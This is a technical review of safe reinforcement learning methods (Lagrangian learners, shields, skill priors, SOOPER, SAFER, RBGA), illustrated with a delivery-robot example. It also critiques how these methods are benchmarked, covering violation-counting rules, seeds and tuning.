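Suppose the delivery robot has no map of a building and must go through one of two identical doors, one leading to a corridor and the other to a staircase. If it picks the left door with probability q, it falls with probability q when the stairs are on the left and 1 − q when they are on the right. One of these probabilities is at least 50%. No algorithm can lower this bound, because the robot's observations are the same in both arrangements until it moves. If only one of ten doors is safe, some arrangement gives the robot at least a 90% chance of falling.

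A camera that shows the stairs would help only if the robot had some reason to treat stairs as dangerous, which is also prior knowledge. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) describes a similar "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one of two actions is unboundedly good and the other unboundedly bad. The paper groups research on safe exploration by the assumption each approach makes to avoid this problem, such as full knowledge of the constraint, a safe action to fall back on, or a mentor who can answer questions.

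One method assumes that the agent can always abstain, which is safe and earns 0. The agent also knows from the start that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation, and that rewards change at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. Suppose acting earns 1 in the familiar situation and the reward can fall by at most 0.1 per unit of distance from it. At a distance of 5, acting earns at least 0.5, so the agent can safely try it. At a distance of 50, acting might earn 1 or lose 4, and the agent can't find out which by abstaining. If every situation is very far from the familiar one, no algorithm can guarantee good results. The proof of this lets the distance grow with the number of decisions.

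Other work, such as *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022), gives the agent a safe baseline policy that is under the limit by a known amount. This amount determines how fast the agent can explore. Suppose the baseline costs 0.5 per trip, the limit is 1 and the worst possible trip costs 10. The robot can then try something unknown on at most 5.3% of trips, because

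0.053 × 10 + 0.947 × 0.5 ≈ 1

If the baseline costs 0.9, the share drops to 1.1%.

Some methods can need less prior knowledge of the environment because they assume that similar states are similarly safe. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) uses a statistical model of how safety varies between states to predict the safety of states the agent has not visited. The agent takes only actions that it can already classify as safe, and avoids states where it would get stuck. If safety changes abruptly, as at the top of a staircase, the model can mistake a dangerous state for a safe one.

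Recordings can also supply the safe policy, which combines the two families of methods. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that starts with a cautious policy learned from offline data or in a simulator. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the cautious policy took over after that action. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy acts instead. For example, if the limit is 25 and the cost so far is 10, then, ignoring discounting, the agent may take an action with an estimate of 12 but not one with an estimate of 16. The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty, so it is higher where the agent has little data.

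Wendl and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the limit in every training episode. Recovery RL also hands control to a second policy, but it has no comparable guarantee in practice. SOOPER has its guarantee because it assumes that its cautious policy meets the limit under every model of the environment consistent with the initial information, that the true environment is among those models, and that the environment responds smoothly to changes in state and action. A policy cloned from careful people does not necessarily meet the limit under all of those models. Vignola and colleagues add that the initial model can come from offline data or a simulator, provided that the designer has a meaningful bound on its error.

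### One change at a time

The two-route robot shows what happens when these assumptions fail. The comparison uses three versions of it:

- The Lagrangian learner trains online and ends with the best mixture, 25% short trips.
- The shield treats the corridor as unsafe and blocks the short route completely.
- The skill prior comes from logs with 2% short trips, and the policy maximises reward with α = 4, which gives about 5% short trips.

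The table shows the true average cost per trip, against a limit of 1. A finished policy is one that no longer learns.

| Situation | Lagrangian, still learning | Lagrangian, finished | Shield | Skill prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Long route now costs 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 2.1 |
| Cost signal records only a quarter of the harm | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| No short trips in the logs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
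| Less grip | 1 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

**The long route becomes hazardous.** Building work raises the cost of each long trip to 2, so no policy can meet the limit. If the Lagrangian learner is still training, λ rises until it passes 2, after which the robot always takes the long route because it is less harmful. λ keeps rising for as long as training continues, which an engineer could use as a warning. The engineer gets no such warning from the finished policy, which also does worse. The shield always sends the robot along the long route because its model still lists that route as safe. If the designer corrects the model, no shield exists, because every action leads to an unsafe state. The skill prior favours the long route, whatever its current cost, because that route was common in the logs.

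All three methods would need another option, such as waiting at the depot, with zero reward and zero cost. The Lagrangian learner could then find a new mixture, taking the long route on half its trips and waiting on the other half, which meets the limit with an average reward of 3. A corrected shield would allow only waiting. The skill prior would make waiting unlikely unless the demonstrators had sometimes waited.

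**The cost signal misses one harm.** Three of the four corridor steps pass a nursery, and the robot's sensor detects adults but not small children, so it records a cost of 1 per short trip instead of 4. In the logs, "always short" then appears to meet the limit exactly, so λ stays at zero and the robot passes the nursery on every trip. The shield misses the same three steps if its designer used the same sensor to decide which steps are unsafe. It still blocks the route, but only because one recorded unsafe step is enough. If the nursery took up all four steps, the shield would allow every short trip.

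The skill prior does better here because the people who made the logs saw the children and usually went the long way. The robot picks up their caution, though no one wrote it down. But this protection is weak. With α = 1 instead of 4, the robot takes the short route on 53% of trips, at a true cost of 2.1.

**The data contain no short trips.** This doesn't affect an online Lagrangian learner, which ignores the logs and learns about the corridor by driving through it. An offline Lagrangian learner has to guess the short route's cost, and it would collect no new data to correct an underestimate. A shield built from a written rule is also unaffected. A robust shield built from data would have no samples of the corridor, so it would have to assume the worst case and block it.

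If the skill prior gives the short route a probability of exactly zero, the robot can never take it. The robot is safe but loses the extra reward that the limit permits. But a neural network rarely gives an action a probability of exactly zero. If it gives the short route a probability of one in a million, the robot still almost never takes it with α = 4. With α = 0.25, the reward multiplies the odds by e^16, or about 9 million, and the robot takes the short route on about 90% of trips.

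Polished floors reduce the robot's grip and make its wheels slip. The short route's cost rises to 6 because the robot spends longer among people, and the long route's cost rises to 0.5 because the robot sometimes slides at a bend. A Lagrangian learner that is still training records the higher costs and reduces the short route to about 9% of its trips. One that has finished training keeps its old mix of routes and incurs nearly twice the permitted cost. The shield stays within the limit but no longer prevents every violation, because its model does not include sliding.

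The same error can affect a shield that controls speed. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, a robot moving at 2 metres per second can stop in about 0.34 metres. On a floor with a coefficient of 0.3, it needs 0.68 metres. A shield that starts braking half a metre from a crossing will therefore stop the robot in time on the first floor but not on the second. Skills have a similar problem. The decoder produces the same ten motor commands on both floors, so a turn that clears a corner on the first may hit the wall on the second.

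*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* (Ganguly and Ghosh, 2025) studies policies that must meet the limit under every set of transition probabilities in a chosen range. If the range includes both floors, the robot has to plan for the slippery one and take the short route on 9% of trips. It then earns 6.36 even on the old floor, where it could have earned 7. The usual Lagrangian argument doesn't apply because the duality gap may not be zero in robust problems. The method instead adds the remaining budget to the state, as a shield with a risk allowance does. The method protects against a change in grip only if the designer's range includes that change.

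### Does a constraint only move the problem?

The nursery example illustrates the standard objection to constrained reinforcement learning, which is that a constraint only moves the difficulty of specifying good behaviour into the cost function.

Ray and colleagues reply that agents can learn costs from human judgements and reuse them across tasks. They expect a separate cost to be easier to learn, because learning algorithms usually need less data when they exploit the structure of a problem. Safe RLHF supports the claim about human judgements, because its learned cost helped cut harmful responses sharply. But its cost model misjudged 14% of test responses, so learning a cost does not guard against omissions.

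There is less evidence that costs carry over between tasks. SafeVLA used the same five checks for finding, picking up and fetching objects, although success meant something different in each task. That supports reuse, but its costs were programmed rather than learned. SQRL's critic carried over from slow to faster walking, which is a small change with the same robot and the same kind of fall. Spoor and colleagues found that the best fixed penalty varied widely between tasks, which favours keeping cost separate from reward. But the severity of a given limit also varied widely, so a designer who reuses a cost function may still have to choose a new limit.

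A cost learned on one task may not suit another. In an example from Slack and colleagues, a household robot can safely drop a sponge, but not a cast-iron pot while cooking. A cost for dropping objects, learned from cleaning tasks, would therefore be wrong in the kitchen. Ray and colleagues' example, a cost for hitting people, is unusually easy to reuse because hitting someone is harmful in almost any task.

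SAFER (Slack and colleagues) uses labelled recordings instead of a written safety rule, because people can often recognise a violation in a recording even if they cannot define every violation in advance. The only violation in its experiments was touching the box, which a programmer can define in one line. The results show that labels can convey a simple rule to a robot, but the experiments do not test whether labels can convey a rule that nobody knows how to write, which is the situation that motivates the method.

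Labels don't cover harms too rare to appear in the recordings. A written rule can forbid an accident that has never happened, but only if the person who wrote the rule thought of that accident.

Even plentiful labels can fit more than one rule. Suppose every unsafe example in the delivery robot's logs shows people in the corridor, and every safe one shows the long route with nobody on it. "Stay out of the corridor" and "keep away from people" both fit these labels. But if the corridor is empty and visitors crowd the long route, the first rule favors the long route and the second favors the corridor. A recording of an empty corridor, labelled safe, would help distinguish the rules, but the designer would think to collect one only after noticing the ambiguity.

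## What has been tested against what

Experiments could settle some of these disagreements, but researchers have rarely run constraint-based and skill-based methods on the same tasks. The table lists the methods each team compared with its own, except agents that ignore safety.

| Method | Rivals with a constraint, cost or penalty | Rivals with skills or imitation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO (Safety Gym) | One another | None |
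| Shield with a risk allowance | CPO, PPO-Lagrangian | None |
| Recovery RL | Lagrangian relaxation, RCPO, SQRL, risk-sensitive policy optimization, fixed penalty | None |
| SAFER | None | PARROT, Contextual PARROT, Prior-Explore |
| SSkP | Recovery RL, CPQ, SMBPO | Its own version without a risk predictor |
| LSPC | CDT, FISOR and other offline methods | BC-Safe |
| SafeVLA | Fixed penalty | SPOC |
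| Safe RLHF | Fixed penalties | Alpaca-7B |

No row compares a method that learns skills with a standard online Lagrangian method or a formal shield. Combining results from separate experiments doesn't establish that SSkP beats Lagrangian methods either. Recovery RL had fewer violations than Lagrangian methods in one experiment, and SSkP scored at least as well as Recovery RL in another, but the two experiments used different robots, data and scores. The evidence that Recovery RL beats Lagrangian methods is also weak, since PPO-Lagrangian had far fewer falls than a PPO version of Recovery RL in two of the three tasks in the SafeExplorer paper.

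Slack and colleagues had a good reason not to treat constraint-based methods as competitors, since SAFER is meant for situations where nobody can supply a cost signal during online training. But a constraint-based method could still have served as a reference point. The simulator already counted violations to score the agents, and giving those counts to a Lagrangian agent during training would have shown how much safety is lost without them.

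PPO-Lagrangian would have been a poor baseline for SAFER, at least with the Safety Gym settings. Ray and colleagues collected 30,000 steps before each policy update for the simpler robots, so the agent would have updated its policy only once in SAFER's 50,000 online steps. A Lagrangian version of SAC, the algorithm that already trains SAFER's high-level policy, would have been a fairer baseline.

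### Skills compared with a learner that sees the cost

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) reports the closest thing to a direct test. It compares a method that learns skills from offline data, without separate safety labels, to the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which received the true safety signal.

The data are pairs of trajectories, each labelled with the one a user prefers. The users have different goals, such as running at different speeds, but share a safety rule. An encoder compresses a set of one user's choices into a code, and a low-level policy learns to behave as a user with that code would want, so each code is a skill. On a new task, a high-level policy picks a code at every step. Its objective contains only the task reward and a penalty for codes unlike those of the users.

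The two versions of the method learn the skills differently. Safe-VPL first learns a reward function from the preferences and then trains the low-level policy on it, while Safe-CPL trains the policy directly on the preferences. Another agent, SOPL, doesn't use skills. It learns a reward from preferences that concern only safety and adds that reward to the task reward, so it has cleaner information than the skill methods.

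The table lists reward first, then cost. Reward is scaled so that 0 matches a random agent and 1 matches CDT, and cost is scaled so that 1 matches an agent that ignores safety.

| Task | CDT with true safety signal | Safe-VPL | Safe-CPL | SOPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 1.00, 0.038 | 0.98, 0.166 | 0.98, 0.069 | 0.98, 0.024 |
| Run | 1.00, 0.000 | 0.95, 0.000 | 0.97, 0.000 | 0.99, 0.000 |
| Circle | 1.00, 0.000 | 0.90, 0.000 | 0.91, 0.000 | 1.04, 0.000 |
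| Ant | 1.00, 0.002 | 0.90, 0.001 | 0.76, 0.007 | 0.98, 0.007 |
| Swimmer | 1.00, 0.000 | 0.88, 0.001 | 0.99, 0.005 | 1.34, 0.014 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.00, 0.000 | 0.96, 0.004 | 0.92, 0.018 | 0.93, 0.014 |
| Average | 1.00, 0.01 | 0.93, 0.03 | 0.92, 0.02 | 1.04, 0.01 |

The skill methods cut cost by about 97% and earned over 90% of CDT's reward, although their agents never received a cost signal. CDT did slightly better on both cost and reward. In Reach, the one task where CDT had a noticeable cost, Safe-VPL's cost was more than four times CDT's.

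CDT is not an upper bound on performance, although Lin and Brown call it an oracle. In Swimmer, SOPL earned 34% more reward than CDT at a small fraction of the unsafe agent's cost. Several later methods have also outperformed CDT on the DSRL benchmark, so a stronger constrained method might widen the gap between constrained methods and SOPL.

The preferences also suited the skill methods. A program generated them from the true rewards, including a safety penalty that all users shared. The accompanying theory assumes a penalty so large that every user prefers any safe trajectory to any unsafe one. For trajectories of 50 steps in which a user's own goal adds or subtracts at most 1 per step, the penalty for a single unsafe step would have to exceed 100. Real people may accept a small risk for a faster trip. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the preference labels at random, safety got worse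 while task reward hardly changed, so a designer who monitored only task reward would miss the problem.

Lin and Brown also trained the high-level policy online and reached similar conclusions. The reference agent was SAC with the true safety penalty added to its reward, so the comparison with an online CMDP method has not yet been done.

### A Lagrangian learner with an offline guide

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RBGA*, tested what recorded behaviour adds to a Lagrangian method. Their agent has a fixed guide policy, learned offline, and a second policy that SAC-Lagrangian trains online from scratch. The guide is a complete policy rather than a set of skills. It can act only early in each episode, for a period that shrinks to nothing during training.

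While the guide is available, the agent chooses between the two policies by comparing their estimated future costs with what remains of the cost limit. Suppose the limit is 30 and the robot has incurred a cost of 22, leaving 8. If the estimate is 6 for the guide's action and 5 for the new policy's, the guide acts, provided that the designer allows its estimate to be higher by a margin of at least 1. If the estimates are 10 and 7, the new policy acts. If both exceed 8, the agent takes the action with the lower estimate.

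In four simulated tasks in which two robot hands pass objects to each other, RBGA earned more reward and succeeded more often than all six rivals, including SAC-Lagrangian trained from scratch and SAC-Lagrangian started from the offline policy and its value estimates. The results suggest that it matters how an agent uses recorded behaviour, as well as whether it has any. However, they are based on three training runs per method, and Yu and colleagues had to add cost estimates and multipliers to four of the rivals, which were designed for tasks without constraints.

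RBGA's cost stayed close to the limit but not always below it. The paper bounds the combined policy's excess cost by the new policy's own excess plus terms for the guide and for estimation errors. The bound is therefore weak early in training, when the new policy may be far over the limit.

### The same accident under three counting rules

Safety Gym counts the unsafe steps in each 1,000-step episode and compares the average with a limit of 25. SAFER's experiments count unsafe steps over 50,000 training steps. SSkP's experiments end an episode at the first violation, so each episode has at most one.

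Suppose that in every 1,000-step episode, one robot arm leans on a box for 30 steps in a row, starting at step 200, while another makes 30 separate one-step touches, evenly spread. The table shows what each rule would record if neither arm learned anything.

| Counting rule | One long contact | Thirty short touches |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym: cost per episode | 30 | 30 |
| SAFER: violations in 50,000 steps | 1,500 | 1,500 |
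| SSkP: violations in 50,000 steps | 250 | about 1,500 |

Under SSkP's rule, the first arm's episodes end after 200 steps, so 50,000 steps contain 250 episodes with one violation each. The second arm's episodes end after about 33 steps. Unlike the other rules, this one distinguishes between the two arms, but it does not measure how long a contact would have lasted.

SAFER's 1,707 violations on Task 5 amount to 3.4% of its 50,000 training steps. This figure isn't directly comparable to Safety Gym's limit of 25 per 1,000 steps, or 2.5%, because it is an average over training and the limit applies to the finished policy. It also doesn't measure how hard the arm hit the box or how often it reached inside, where contact was possible.

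Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate to a raw total because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, but they warn that a much longer run could average out early harm. If an agent commits 5,000 violations in its first 50,000 steps and none afterwards, its rate falls from 10% at 50,000 steps to 0.5% at one million. Safety Gym's simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, 200 times as long as SAFER's agents.

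Even papers that share a benchmark can use different standards. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a cost limit of 40 in Safety Gym tasks, so an agent with a cost of 30 would pass there but fail under the original limit of 25. The paper describes the rival method SafeDreamer as too conservative because it had zero cost and earned little reward. Yu and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no cost in their benchmark with a continuous one, so their costs can't be compared with earlier results on the same tasks.

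The tasks also differ in how safety relates to reward. Safety Gym's hazards are circles on the floor that the robot can drive through without slowing down, so ignoring them often earns more reward. In SSkP's tasks, a fall ends the episode and all further reward, so maximizing reward already favors staying upright. Success on SSkP's tasks therefore does not show that a skill method would give up reward to stay safe, as a cost limit is meant to require.

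### Counting the violations in the recordings

SAFER's totals cover only online training, which took 300,000 steps for the six test tasks together. Before that, a scripted policy had recorded 40 million steps across 40 tasks. Slack and colleagues do not report how many contacts the scripted policy made.

The recordings pay for themselves, in violations, after

n = V / (v_without − v_with)

new tasks, where V is the number of violations in the recordings and the other two terms are the violations per new task without and with SAFER. Across the six test tasks, SAC averaged 1,609 violations and SAFER 473, a saving of 1,136 per task. PARROT is not a suitable baseline here because it needs recordings as well.

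The next table uses three hypothetical violation rates for the recordings. SAC almost never succeeded within 50,000 steps, so the last column is calculated as if it could learn each task in a million steps at the same violation rate.

| Unsafe share of recorded steps | Violations in recordings | Tasks to break even, SAC trained for 50,000 steps | Tasks to break even, SAC trained for 1,000,000 steps |
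|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 40,000 | 36 | 2 |
| 2% | 800,000 | 705 | 26 |
| 10% | 4,000,000 | 3,522 | 127 |

In these figures, every violation counts as equally harmful. If staged contacts with a soft dummy box did a tenth as much damage, the designer would need about a tenth as many tasks. Violations in a simulator or in logs of past accidents would add no harm. The case for SAFER is therefore strong when such data already exist or there are many similar tasks to learn, but weak for a single new task on a real machine.

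The results for other methods also omit safety violations from earlier training. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* uses demonstrations from an already trained agent. Lin and Brown trained two agents for each goal, one with a safety penalty and one without, and put both agents' experience into the dataset. Their comparison with CDT is still fair because CDT learned from the same dataset, but a comparison with an agent trained from scratch would have to count the violations made while producing that data.

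### Seeds, tuning and the missing experiment

The average cost over several training runs can be within the limit even when some runs exceed it. Spoor and colleagues trained ten PID agents on the HalfCheetah task with a cost limit of 25. The agents' average cost was 16.8, but the standard deviation was 28.3. If every agent had stayed within the limit, the standard deviation could not have been much above 12, so at least one agent must have exceeded the limit.

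The Safety Gym, RBGA and crowd-preference experiments each used three runs, which can easily miss failures that occur in only some training runs. If one training run in five produces an agent that breaks the constraint, three runs will all look safe 51% of the time, and ten runs will all look safe 11% of the time. SAFER's results table gives standard deviations without the number of runs, which makes its uncertainty hard to judge.

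Researchers also tend to know their own method better than its rivals. Slack and colleagues tuned PARROT over settings that allow 24 combinations, but the settings they list for SAFER allow 96, though they may not have tried them all. They also compared SAFER's 15% bound with other values on Task 5, one of the six tasks in the final comparison. If that test guided their choice, SAFER had an advantage on that task. The SSkP paper used the official code for Recovery RL, but its list of settings omits Recovery RL's risk threshold, which affects when the recovery policy takes over.

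Standard methods can get very different results in competitors' tests. Ray and colleagues found that Lagrangian methods met Safety Gym's limits fairly reliably, while *SB-TRPO* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that PPO-Lagrangian "often collapses to poor reward, poor safety, or both". The second paper judges agents on hard constraints rather than on average cost alone, so both reports could be accurate. But neither team had much reason to tune PPO-Lagrangian for the other's criterion.

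In 2019, Ray and colleagues suggested a test that would suit both families, in which the task changes but the safety requirement stays the same. Safety Gym's easier Goal and Push tasks could already be used for this. The robot has to reach a target in Goal and push a box to one in Push, and in both it incurs a cost only for entering hazards. A skill method could learn from recordings of the Goal task, a Lagrangian agent could train on that task directly, and both could then learn Push under the same cost limit. The score would have to include violations from both stages. None of the teams in the first table ran this experiment with both kinds of method.
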